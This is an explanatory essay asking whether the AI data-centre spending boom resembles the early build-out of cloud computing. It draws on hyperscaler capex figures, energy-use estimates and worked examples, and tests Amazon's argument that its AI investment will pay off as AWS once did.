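# Does the AI investment boom resemble the early years of cloud computing, and what would that mean for data-centre demand?

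## The two build-outs and the ways of measuring data-centre demand

The AI investment boom is the surge of spending on data centres, and on the chips and power equipment inside them, that followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A handful of American technology companies account for most of it. They are spending the money well before they can earn most of the income from it, so investors and commentators often judge the boom against two earlier build-outs. The first is cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google built ahead of its revenue from the mid-2000s onwards, and which paid off. The second is the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. They laid far more than their customers could use at the time, and many of them went bankrupt.

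Whether AI resembles the early cloud depends on whether customers are paying for it and whether that revenue will recover the investment before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. What a resemblance would mean for data-centre demand is a separate question. Cloud providers grew partly by taking over work that their customers' own servers had done, so not all of their growth was growth in the world's computing.

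### What the money buys

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as storing a company's files or sending out web pages. A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. An organisation can buy servers and run them itself, in its own or rented rooms, or it can use cloud computing, which means renting computing, storage or software over the internet from a provider that owns the machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 65 per cent of the cloud market, according to figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). The industry calls companies with data centres on this scale hyperscalers. Meta usually counts as a fourth, though it runs its data centres mainly for its own applications.

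Ordinary servers rely on general-purpose processors. AI models consist of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do several orders of magnitude faster because they have thousands of small computing cores working in parallel. Nvidia designs the best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google has its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). These chips need denser power, stronger cooling and faster networking than ordinary servers, so an AI data centre is a different and much more expensive building. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that one modern rack, a cabinet holding 72 GPUs, costs about $4.5 million including land, building, cooling and electrical systems. The rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of that.

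AI companies use the chips for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Developers measure and price it in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The distinction matters for demand because developers decide how much to spend on training, as a bet on future sales, whereas inference rises and falls with the number of requests people make. Inference is now growing faster. The *2026 AI Server Outlook* from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm that follows the hardware trade, forecasts that computing power will rise by 122 per cent for inference and 56 per cent for training in 2026.

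### From the cloud build-out to the AI build-out

Amazon opened the first of the big clouds in 2006, when its Amazon Web Services division (AWS) began renting out storage and virtual servers. Google followed in 2008 with a service for running web applications, and Microsoft opened its cloud, Azure, to paying customers in 2010. Carpinelli and colleagues date the cloud build-out to 2010–2015 when comparing its effect on American growth with that of AI, though building continued long afterwards as more organisations moved work off their own servers. In the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025, the three clouds took in about $350 billion. The earlier capital spending looks modest now. In *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the American fund manager Vanguard, the total was $97 billion in 2020 and $159 billion in 2022. It fell slightly in 2023, then rose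 sharply.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company results, puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is 84 per cent more than a year earlier and more than twice what the hyperscalers spent in the whole of 2020. The four companies' forecasts to investors, known as guidance, add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion for 2026.

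| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | about $220bn | 30% |
| Google | $51.4bn | $195–205bn | 27% |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about $170bn | 23% |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135–145bn | 19% |
| Total | over $210bn | $720–740bn | |

The shares use the middle of each range. By the end of September the four had spent a little over $515 billion, so they must spend at least another $200 billion or so this year to meet their guidance. Microsoft's estimate fell by $5 billion in October, apparently because of supply problems. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, spoke of late deliveries of capacity from other companies and told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

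For 2027 Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's chart is close to that, at about $1.1 trillion, up from $777 billion in 2026. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports a much higher forecast, which TrendForce made in October, of more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60 per cent from $957 billion. Much of the gap arises because TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. After 2027, the consensus is that spending will stay roughly level until 2030, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year.

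### What the capex figures leave unclear

Not all of this money is for AI. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter capex, about 65 per cent, and the rest went to the company's other businesses, which include its warehouses. Within the cloud divisions, the hyperscalers publish no formal split between AI and conventional services, so outsiders cannot separate the two. Carpinelli and colleagues, who note this gap, thought in January 2026 that conventional services probably still brought in most of the revenue, though that may already have changed. Google attributes the "vast majority" of its third-quarter capex to technical infrastructure in support of AI, but this is the company's own description, and a server bought for AI can sit in a building that also supports conventional cloud services.

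The companies also define capex differently. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports its purchases of property and equipment, which Rijo (2026) tabulates by quarter in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Meta adds the principal it repays on finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases), according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The figures also omit some construction, at least for a while. Meta owns only a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and Fitzgerald reports that Meta will begin paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Its partners' share of the construction is not counted in Meta's capex. The totals therefore show the scale of the boom but are too rough for fine comparisons between companies.

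A bigger difficulty in using these figures to measure demand for data centres is that a dollar of capex does not buy a fixed amount of computing. Contract prices for server memory rose by 64 per cent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts a further rise of about 270 per cent in 2026. The firm estimates that memory will take 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe as it stands. Applied to capex of $1.5 trillion, it implies spending of about $1 trillion on memory. That is roughly nine-tenths of what TrendForce's own October forecast implies buyers worldwide will spend on servers of every kind, and processors and networking equipment would have to fit into what was left.

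The direction is much more certain than the exact share, because comparing spending with the number of machines shipped shows the same gap. According to EconoTimes, TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise by more than 90 per cent in 2027 and shipments by almost 36 per cent, or about 40 per cent more revenue per server. For Nvidia's large racks, TrendForce forecasts growth of just over 50 per cent in units and 214 per cent in value, which about doubles the value per rack. Some of the extra money buys more computing power, since each new generation of rack does more work than the last, but a doubling of capex doesn't necessarily mean that capacity doubles.

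### Four meanings of "data-centre demand"

Capex measures supply, based on what builders think they will need. People who talk about demand for data centres may mean any of four other things.

Data-centre demand may mean customers' spending on cloud and AI services. Google Cloud's revenue, for instance, rose by 103 per cent over the year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). This measure matters most to investors. It is slightly imprecise because Google now also sells complete TPU systems, and customers who buy them are not renting space in its data centres. Rijo reports that those sales contributed meaningfully to the cloud division's growth.

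Data-centre demand may mean the amount of computing work done. A rough unit is the compute instance (one virtual server) for conventional cloud services and the token for AI. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through the API connecting other companies' software to Google's models grew by 40 per cent in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Four quarters at that pace would multiply the traffic almost fourfold, compared with a doubling of Google Cloud's revenue. That revenue includes storage, databases and much else, so the comparison can't show how far prices have fallen. Tokens also represent uneven amounts of work, because a large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one.

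Engineers and grid planners are more likely to use "demand" to mean power capacity, the most electricity a data centre can draw at any moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). An operator has to secure this capacity before the first customer arrives. They may also mean the electricity used over a period, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), which determines how much fuel power stations burn. A data centre with 1 GW of capacity would use 8.76 TWh a year if it ran at full power for all 8,760 hours. Actual use is lower because the machines don't all run at full power all the time.

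The four measures are connected. Customers' spending is the amount of work multiplied by the price per unit of work. Electricity use is the amount of work multiplied by the electricity used per unit. Power capacity must at least equal the highest draw. But prices and efficiency change fast, so the measures can change by very different amounts in a single year, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a provider has one data centre with a capacity of 0.1 GW, or 100 megawatts (MW). In the first year it processes 1,000 trillion tokens at $2 per million, and its average draw is 60 MW. The provider then replaces its chips with ones that do twice as much work with the same electricity, and cuts its price to 80 cents per million tokens. Customers respond by using three times as many tokens. Three times the work at half the electricity per token raises the average draw to 90 MW, which the data centre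 can still supply if the load is steady.

| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing work | 1,000 trillion tokens | 3,000 trillion tokens | +200% |
| Customers' spending | $2.0bn | $2.4bn | +20% |
| Electricity used | 0.53 TWh | 0.79 TWh | +50% |
| Power capacity | 0.1 GW | 0.1 GW | none |

Depending on the measure, one could truthfully report that demand at this provider had tripled or that it had not grown at all. Small changes to the assumptions also change the results considerably. If customers had only doubled their use, spending would have fallen by a fifth, to $1.6 billion, while the electricity bill would have stayed the same. After a 60 per cent price cut, use must reach two and a half times its earlier level to keep revenue unchanged. If the new chips had been no more efficient than the old ones, tripled use would have required an average of 180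 MW, and the provider would have had to find another site.

An investor who believes that AI will repeat the cloud's success is predicting how much customers will spend. A utility deciding whether to build a power station also needs to estimate how much computing that spending will buy and how much electricity the computing will use. It cannot get either estimate from the cloud's commercial success.

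## How cloud computing displaced company-owned servers

In the early 2000s an organisation that needed more computing power usually bought a server. It had to guess its peak load and then wait weeks for delivery, so it tended to buy too much. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), an early analysis of cloud economics from the University of California, Berkeley, cites estimates that average server utilisation (the share of capacity in use) was only 5 to 20 per cent. Peak load on many services was two to ten times the average, and few owners risked buying less capacity than the peak required.

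When Amazon began renting out storage and virtual servers in 2006, it took over the job of forecasting how much computing capacity its customers would need. Customers could sign up with only a credit card and no contract. A new virtual server was ready within two to five minutes and cost 10 cents an hour for as long as the customer kept it. Intel had tried to rent out computing in 2000 and 2001, but its customers had to negotiate a contract and commit for longer, and the service failed.

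Amazon also had a head start. A very large data centre cost on the order of $100 million, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already built such centres, and the software to run them, for their own websites. According to Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, the company had first developed many of the AWS technologies for internal use. Amazon could therefore earn extra revenue from skills and equipment it needed anyway. Trying this was cheaper than building data centres for customers it did not yet have.

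### Who moved first and who waited

The cloud suited people with sudden or temporary work. Animoto, a start-up that turned users' photographs into videos, opened its service to Facebook users and went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days. Demand then dropped well below the peak, and Animoto could stop renting the extra servers. An engineer at the Washington Post rented 200 virtual servers to convert 17,481 pages of Hillary Clinton's travel records into a form readers could use online, and finished within nine hours of their release. The job took 1,407 server-hours, or about $140 at 10 cents an hour.

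A few large companies also adopted cloud computing early. The retailer Target ran its shopping site on AWS, and on the day after Thanksgiving in 2008, when several competitors' sites kept failing, Target's was only about 50 per cent slower. But most large companies already had servers and working applications, and they had reasons not to move them. Amazon's storage service failed for two hours in February 2008 and for six to eight hours that July. Armbrust and colleagues thought that few companies' own systems were as reliable, but a company could send its own engineers to fix its own machines. Auditors and privacy laws restricted where some data could go. A supplier might also raise its prices or close, as the online storage company The Linkup did in August 2008 after losing access to as much as 45 per cent of its customers' data.

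Customers who wanted to move to the cloud still had to transfer their data and often had to rewrite old applications. Sending 10 terabytes to Amazon over a 20-megabit-per-second connection took more than 45 days, so it was quicker to post the disks.

Some people in the industry doubted that cloud computing was new. Larry Ellison, then chief executive of the database company Oracle, complained in 2008 that the industry had redefined the term to include everything it already did. He was wrong to dismiss the business, but the loose definition still makes statistics about cloud computing hard to interpret.

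Moving to the cloud could take years. Netflix decided to leave its own data centres for AWS after a database failure in August 2008 stopped it from posting DVDs for three days. It shut down the last of the data-centre systems behind its streaming service in January 2016. Capital One, a large American bank with stricter regulators and older software, closed the last of its eight data centres in 2020. Netflix's viewing grew about a thousandfold during its move, so nearly everything it ran on AWS by the end was work its old servers had never done. Netflix still delivers video from its own servers inside internet providers' networks.

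### Why fewer machines could do the same work

The cloud's basic saving comes from pooling uneven loads, which reduces the number of servers needed. Suppose that ten firms each have an average load of 10 servers and a peak of 50. Separately, they must own 500 servers, of which 100 are busy on average, so utilisation is 20 per cent. If their peaks come at different times and the combined load never exceeds 150, a provider can serve all ten with 150 servers, and utilisation rises to 67 per cent. A provider can't safely go much higher, because requests start to queue as a data centre fills up. Armbrust and colleagues put the practical limit at 60 to 80 per cent.

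A pooled peak of 150 is a favourable case, in which one firm's busy hours tend to coincide with another's quiet ones. If the firms' loads are unrelated, the average total load still grows in proportion to the number of firms, but the swings around it grow only with the square root of that number. Each firm keeps a margin of 40 servers above its average of 10. For the same degree of safety, ten unrelated firms need a joint margin of 40 × √10, or about 126 servers, which brings their total to 226. A hundred firms need 1,400 servers (1,000 for the average load and 400 for the margin) instead of 5,000, and utilisation reaches 71 per cent. The provider with the most customers therefore gains the most from pooling. Pooling saves nothing when all the customers peak at once, so ten retailers with the same peak on the same November morning would still need all 500 servers.

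Pooling also requires customers to share machines safely. Virtualisation is software that lets one physical server act as several separate ones, each with its own operating system and no access to the others' data. Without it, a provider would have had to give each customer a whole machine, and a customer who needed only a tenth of its capacity would have left the rest idle. Many companies also used virtualisation in their own server rooms, so not every server they removed was replaced by the cloud.

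Large providers paid much less than small ones for network capacity, storage and administration. *Above the Clouds* estimates that in 2006 a data centre with about 1,000 servers paid $95 a month for each megabit per second of network capacity, while one with about 50,000 servers paid $13. Storage cost $2.20 per gigabyte a month in the smaller centre and 40 cents in the larger one. One administrator could look after about 140 servers in the smaller centre and more than 1,000 in the larger one. The larger centre's advantage was between five and seven times, though other estimates at the time put the price advantage at three to five times.

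In 2008, computing that cost $2 to own, including the building, power and cooling, cost $2.56 to rent from Amazon. But the $2 figure applies only if the owner's server is always busy. At 20 per cent utilisation, the owner pays $10 for the same useful work. Owning was cheaper only above 78 per cent utilisation (2 divided by 2.56), which hardly any company reached. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of renting, because customers also left some of their rented servers idle. However, they could stop renting those within the hour, whereas a company that bought a $2,100 server to last three years and retired it after one had wasted $1,400. Renting therefore moved the risk of having too many machines from the customer to the provider.

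Software sold as a service removed the customer's need for a server. Previously, a small firm that wanted a customer database had to buy the program and a server to run it on, and pay someone to maintain both. With Salesforce, its staff opened a web page and the firm paid for each user. Salesforce ran the same system for customers with anywhere from two users to more than 40,000. Two users need only a tiny part of a server's capacity, so when a firm that small switched off its own machine, Salesforce needed almost no extra capacity to replace it.

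### Falling prices and rising profits

Competition and cheaper hardware then brought prices down. The Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020) cites price indices built by the economist David Byrne and colleagues, in which processing prices fell by about half between 2009 and the end of 2016 and storage prices by 70 to 80 per cent. Fortune (2016) reported Deutsche Bank's finding that price cuts had been most frequent in early 2014 and that AWS's basic prices had since fallen by 10 to 20 per cent a year. If both sets of figures are right, a large part of the halving in processing prices came after the well-publicised price war of early 2014.

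Customers' use grew faster than prices fell. Revenue from web services rose by 70 per cent in 2015 and 55 per cent in 2016, according to *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of later work by Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel. Revenue growth of 70 per cent with prices down 10 to 20 per cent means that the amount of work sold roughly doubled in 2015. This estimate is approximate because the price figures cover basic services, and customers were also buying more elaborate ones.

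For nine years outsiders could not tell whether Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made money, because Amazon combined its results with those of other activities. Amazon was a retailer with thin margins and heavy spending, and some investors suspected that the cloud was running at a loss. The first separate figures, published in April 2015, showed that AWS had first-quarter revenue of $1.57 billion, up 49 per cent from a year earlier. Its operating profit was $265 million, or 17 per cent of revenue, before the cost of paying staff in shares. Revenue for the whole year was $7.9 billion. Amazon's managers now point to this history when they defend spending on AI.

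The disclosure showed that AWS could cut prices and still earn a profit. It gave less information about how soon the investment had paid for itself. Operating profit deducts only one year's share of the cost of a server or building, as depreciation, while a fast-growing provider is spending cash on the much larger fleet it will need next year.

### Six times the work for almost the same electricity

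Several forecasters predicted that commercial success on this scale would make data centres' electricity use increase sharply. There are no official worldwide statistics on that use, so researchers have to estimate it. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, describe two methods. An extrapolation scales up an old estimate in line with something easier to measure, such as internet traffic. Some well-known extrapolations suggested that use had doubled since 2010. A bottom-up estimate multiplies the number of each kind of device by the electricity it typically uses, adds up the results, and then adds the electricity for cooling and other overheads. For example, a thousand servers that draw an average of 200 watts each use 1.75 gigawatt-hours in a year. If overheads add half as much again, the data centre uses 2.6 gigawatt-hours.

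Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, used the bottom-up method to estimate data centres' energy use worldwide from 2010 to 2018. Their model covers servers, storage drives, network devices and cooling, by type of data centre and by region. It also accounts for equipment improving over time and work moving between small and large data centres, which extrapolations mostly miss. Its data on computing work comes from counts of compute instances by Cisco, the network-equipment company.

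*Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020), which summarises a paper Koomey co-wrote, reports that the number of computing instances rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level by 2018. Storage capacity rose 26-fold and data-centre traffic 11-fold, but the number of physical servers rose by only 30 per cent and electricity use by 6 per cent, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh.

Efficiency gains almost cancelled out the growth in computing work. Over eight years, the work grew to 6.5 times its original level, while electricity per instance fell by about 20 per cent a year, leaving it at 0.8⁸, or 0.168, of its original level. Multiplying the two gives total electricity use of about 1.09 times the starting amount. The published totals give 1.06 because the exact annual decline was slightly more than 20 per cent.

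The same figures also show where most of the saving came from. Electricity per instance is the number of servers per instance multiplied by the electricity per server:

6.5 (instances) × 0.20 (servers per instance) × 0.81 (electricity per server) = 1.06

Between 2010 and 2018, the number of servers per instance fell by four-fifths, because servers became more powerful and virtualisation let operators run more instances on each one. Electricity use per server, including a share of storage, networks and cooling, fell by only about a fifth. Better cooling and power supply can account for that whole decline, since power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, fell by 25 per cent. The average server, with the storage and network devices around it, therefore used slightly more electricity in 2018 than in 2010 and did several times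 as much work. The exact increase in work is uncertain because providers can make an instance larger or smaller.

The near-flat total is also open to dispute, mainly because a rival bottom-up estimate is about twice as high. *How much energy do data centers use?* compares an estimate of 196 TWh for 2020, from Masanet and colleagues, with 400 TWh from the German researcher Ralph Hintemann. The page draws on a review of 258 published estimates, in which the reviewers judged only these two groups' global models credible. Hintemann believes that electricity use kept rising significantly. But efficiency would still have improved greatly even if electricity use had doubled. With 6.5 times as many instances, electricity use per instance would have fallen by more than two-thirds.

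American figures look more like the lower estimate. Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) gives earlier estimates of 61 TWh for 2006 and 70 TWh for 2014. Several researchers worked on both the American and the global models, so the American figures do not independently confirm the lower estimate.

### How much work the cloud took over

In 2010, 79 per cent of data-centre computing took place in smaller, traditional centres, mostly owned by companies outside the technology industry. By 2018, 89 per cent took place in large cloud data centres, according to figures that Boyden, a recruitment firm, quotes from a New York Times report on a study. These percentages overstate the move away from traditional centres, because total computing grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level. If the world ran 100 units of work in 2010, traditional centres ran 79 of them. In 2018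 they ran 11 per cent of 650, or about 72, which was only about a tenth less.

Cloud and hyperscale centres used about 20 per cent of the world's data-centre electricity in 2010 and about 65 per cent in 2018, according to *Data centres, energy efficiency, and energy transitions*, a presentation by an analyst at the International Energy Agency (Kamiya, 2021).

| | 2010 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
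| Work in traditional data centres | 79 units | 72 units | −9% |
| Work in cloud and hyperscale data centres | 21 units | 579 units | 28 times as much |
| Electricity in traditional data centres | 155 TWh | 72 TWh | −54% |
| Electricity in cloud and hyperscale data centres | 39 TWh | 133 TWh | 3.4 times as much |

Traditional centres halved their electricity use but still ran nearly as many instances, because the companies that kept their own servers adopted virtualisation and newer machines. The workload of these centres fell by 7 or 8 units, little more than 1 per cent of the cloud's growth of about 558 units.

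This is a net figure, and it probably understates the migration, because companies may have filled their old servers with new work as they moved other work out. But even if all 79 units from 2010 had moved to the cloud, they would account for only 14 per cent of its growth. At least 86 per cent of the growth was work that did not exist in 2010. Some of it may have started on company-owned servers and moved later, and companies would have bought servers for some of the rest if they had been unable to rent. The cloud displaced those future purchases much more than it displaced existing work, though nobody can say how many of the purchases companies would have made at the higher cost of owning.

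"Cloud" here also covers more than rented computing. It includes the applications companies such as Google and Facebook run for their own users, and Cisco's definition takes in private clouds, which organisations run for themselves. SiliconANGLE (2020) cites an analyst firm's estimate that only 30 per cent of companies' workloads ran on a major public cloud in January 2020. That is compatible with the 89 per cent if much of the new work was search, video and social media that had never run in a company's server room.

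A count of American servers suggests that replacement played a somewhat larger role. Berkeley Lab estimates that the United States had 14 million servers in 2014 and 21 million in 2020. The share in hyperscale centres and colocation centres (which rent out space and power for customers' own machines) rose from 20 per cent to 57 per cent. The number everywhere else fell by a fifth, from about 11.2 million to 9.0 million, although some of the missing servers may only have moved to colocation centres under the same owner. Hyperscale centres alone grew from about 1.1 million servers to 5.3 million.

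Each hyperscale server could replace several company-owned ones because it was much busier. The Berkeley model uses an assumed average utilisation of 11 per cent in companies' own centres in 2014 and 45 per cent in hyperscale ones. At those rates, and if the servers were equally fast, about half a million hyperscale machines could do the work of the 2.2 million that disappeared. Hyperscale companies added 4.1 million, so here too most of the new capacity must have served new work. These figures are uncertain, and the same laboratory's numbers have changed considerably before. In 2016 it projected that hyperscale centres would hold 40 per cent of American servers by 2020, but it later estimated that year's share at 25 per cent.

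Moving work to cloud data centres nevertheless saved a lot of electricity. In 2010, an instance used about the same amount in a traditional data centre as in a cloud one. By 2018, on the approximate figures above, it used more than four times as much in a traditional one. If the work done in 2018 had been split between the two as it was in 2010, with each kind as efficient as it actually was in 2018, the world's data centres would have used about 550 TWh that year instead of 205.

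That saving could happen only once. With 89 per cent of instances already in large data centres, moving the rest would have saved only about another 55 TWh. Koomey and his co-authors thought in 2020 that known improvements in efficiency could absorb one more doubling of computing work. Masanet warned in Northwestern Engineering's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020) that electricity use might rise sharply later in the decade. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, the electricity use of the world's data centres grew by 12 per cent a year for five years, reaching about 415 TWh in 2024.

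## The view that AI spending is following the cloud pattern

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has made the most detailed case for comparing AI with the early cloud. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, he wrote that AI was not overhyped, that he saw no bubble (at least for Amazon), and that the company's investment would earn attractive returns. His best-known evidence is a comparison of run rates, which scale the latest month's or quarter's revenue up to a year. AWS had a run rate of $58 million three years after it launched, while its AI services had a run rate of more than $15 billion three years into the AI wave, nearly 260 times as much.

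Jassy also uses the early cloud to explain why Amazon is spending so much cash. Amazon pays for land, power, buildings, chips and servers between 6 and 24 months before it can bill customers for them. It expects the buildings to last 30 years or more, and the chips and servers five or six. While capex grows much faster than revenue, free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) falls, even if every data centre will eventually make a profit. It recovers once the new capacity is earning money and revenue growth overtakes capex growth. Jassy writes that Amazon has "been through this cycle" and liked the results. He recalls that in 2014 a senior colleague opened a review of AWS's plans by asking, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" Amazon published accounts showing that AWS was profitable a year later.

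Jassy adds that Amazon is not spending "on a hunch". Much of what AWS builds in 2026 will start earning in 2027 and 2028, and customers have already committed to pay for a substantial portion of it. OpenAI alone has committed more than $100 billion. AWS also designs its own AI chips, Trainium, which Jassy expects to save tens of billions of dollars in capital spending a year.

Jassy has an interest in making this case, since he was writing to Amazon's shareholders after a year in which its free cash flow fell from $38 billion to $11 billion. GeekWire interpreted the letter as an unstated plea for patience. Jassy also doesn't say how large a "substantial portion" is.

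His argument has held up fairly well so far, but only on revenue. In October 2024 he told analysts that Amazon had to invest in AI data centres and chips before it could charge customers to use them (Fortune, 2024). AWS was then growing by 19 per cent a year, and its growth has since doubled to 39 per cent. The promised recovery in cash has not come. Free cash flow had turned negative by mid-2026, at minus $7.6 billion over twelve months (Fortune, 2026), and by September it was minus $42.4 billion.

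### Why a good investment can lose cash for years

In an invented example of Jassy's cash cycle, each $100 a company invests brings in $30 a year for six years, starting the following year. The company gets back $180 for each $100, a return of about 20 per cent a year. It invests $100 in its first year, $200 in its second and $400 in every year after that. The table compares it with a company that invests the same amounts but earns only $15 a year on each $100, and so gets back only $90 of it over the six years.

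| Year | Spending | Income at $30 | Cash flow at $30 | Income at $15 | Cash flow at $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | −170 | 15 | −185 |
| 3 | 400 | 90 | −310 | 45 | −355 |
| 4 | 400 | 210 | −190 | 105 | −295 |
| 5 | 400 | 330 | −70 | 165 | −235 |
| 6 | 400 | 450 | +50 | 225 | −175 |

The profitable company loses cash for five years, paying out $840 more than it takes in. It recovers the full amount in its tenth year. From the ninth year on, it makes $320 a year, while the unprofitable company loses $40 a year for as long as it keeps investing.

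The two cases look much alike in the first three years. Both lose more cash each year, and the gap between them is so small that an investor without a benchmark could not tell which one was failing. Income growth doesn't distinguish them either, because income triples between the second and third years in both. The difference becomes obvious only after spending levels off.

If spending never levels off, even a good investment can go on losing cash indefinitely. When spending grows at a steady yearly rate g, the income in any year, for each $100 spent in that year, is:

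30 × [1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + … + 1/(1+g)⁶]

This comes to $100 when g is about 20 per cent, the same as the return on the investment. The company generates cash if it grows more slowly than that and consumes cash if it grows faster. Amazon's capex is due to rise by 72 per cent, from $128 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2026. At that pace, the income of the profitable company in the example would cover only 40 per cent of its spending. Negative cash flow during such a rapid expansion therefore shows only that the investment earns less than 72 per cent a year, which is also true of the profitable investment in the example.

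Jassy is right that falling cash flow doesn't prove the investment was a mistake, but it isn't evidence of success either. To judge the investment, an outsider would need to know how much cash Amazon brings in for each dollar of AI equipment already in service, and Amazon doesn't publish that.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats everything the company buys as worn out after six years, while the buildings last much longer. If the rack of chips makes up about two-thirds of the cost, as Carpinelli and colleagues estimate, refitting an existing data centre would cost about $67 for every $100 of the original investment. Even at $15 a year, the new chips would bring in $90 over six years. A company that lost money on its original investment could therefore still make money by refitting and running the data centre, provided the building could supply the power and cooling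 the new chips needed.

### Testing the 260-fold comparison

It is correct that $15 billion is 259 times $58 million, but AWS was selling to very different customers in the two periods. In 2009 it was offering an unfamiliar product, mostly to start-ups, and commentators said large companies and governments would never use it for anything substantial. By the end of 2025 it had a run rate of $142 billion from customers who already kept their data and applications there. Jassy says customers choose AWS for AI partly because they want inference to run close to that data. A service should grow faster at first if the company can sell it to existing customers, whatever size it eventually reaches.

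Some investors see AI's head start over the early internet as a reason for confidence. In *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, an interview published by a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, George points out that the builders of the early internet had to create websites and attract users at the same time. AI tools run on existing networks and clouds, so they can reach a billion people at once. This lowers the risk that new data centres will go years without customers, but it also makes rapid early growth weaker evidence of how large the market will become.

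Capital spending (capex) has grown about as much as the revenue it supports. Amazon's *Form 10-K* for 2010, its annual report to American regulators, lists capex of $333 million in 2008, $373 million in 2009 and $979 million in 2010. TickerLeague, a website that compiles figures from company filings, lists $216 million for 2006 and $224 million for 2007. The table compares capex over the three years before each of Jassy's run rates. The recent total is approximate because the sources count capex slightly differently and the 2024 figure comes from subtracting the reported 2025 increase from the 2025 figure.

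| | Early cloud | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate after three years | $58m | over $15bn |
| Amazon's capex in those three years | $773m (2006–08) | about $260bn (2023–25) |
| Run rate per dollar of capex | 7.5 cents | about 6 cents |
| Capex as a share of Amazon's sales | 1.5% (2009) | 18% (2025) |

Jassy could fairly object that much of the equipment Amazon bought in 2025 had not started earning by early 2026. Excluding the last year of capex from both calculations gives 13 cents for the early cloud and just under 12 cents for AI, which are still close. The 260-fold figure shows how much bigger the AI business is, but not that it earns more on the money invested in it.

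AI is probably further behind the early cloud than the table suggests. The capex figures cover the whole company, including its warehouses, and AWS probably accounted for only a small part of them in 2006–08, when it could use skills and equipment that the retail business needed anyway. AI accounts for much more of the recent spending. Nobody outside Amazon knows the real shares, but if AWS took a quarter of capex in the early period and AI took half in the recent one, the early cloud had a run rate of 30 cents for each dollar invested, compared with about 12 cents for AI. Rising prices also push AI's figure down. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had raised its 2026 capex plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory had become more expensive. The extra $20 billion therefore buys little or no extra capacity.

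Profit margins may be better evidence for the comparison with cloud. On the October 2026 earnings call, Jassy said that operating margins on AI were "well ahead" of those on AWS's original services at a similar stage (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, in the trade publication CRN). That would strongly support his comparison if Amazon had published the margins, but it has not.

### Has Amazon been through this before?

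Amazon has expanded this fast before. Its capex grew tenfold between 2009 and 2012, from $373 million to $3.79 billion, whereas the planned figure for 2026 is about four times that of 2023. Some of the earlier increase went on warehouses and offices, but Amazon prospered afterwards, which suggests that today's slower growth is not alarming in itself.

Amazon is now investing far more relative to its size than it did in the early years of AWS. In 2010, when capex more than doubled, it equalled 28 per cent of Amazon's operating cash flow, leaving $2.5 billion. In the twelve months to September 2026, capex equalled about 125 per cent of operating cash flow. If AWS had failed in its early years, Amazon would have lost a modest sum and carried on as a retailer. It could probably survive a failure in AI too, but the loss would be far larger relative to its size.

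Choosing AWS as the precedent also involves some hindsight. Intel's earlier rental service failed, and an executive at the start of either project could have told shareholders that the company would earn its money back later.

### The forecast of 40 per cent growth

In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) forecast that AWS's revenue would grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Jassy told analysts that AWS would bring in more than $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Amazon's shares still fell 7 per cent in after-hours trading. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) attributes the fall to weakness in the core business and worry about how fast the company is using up cash.

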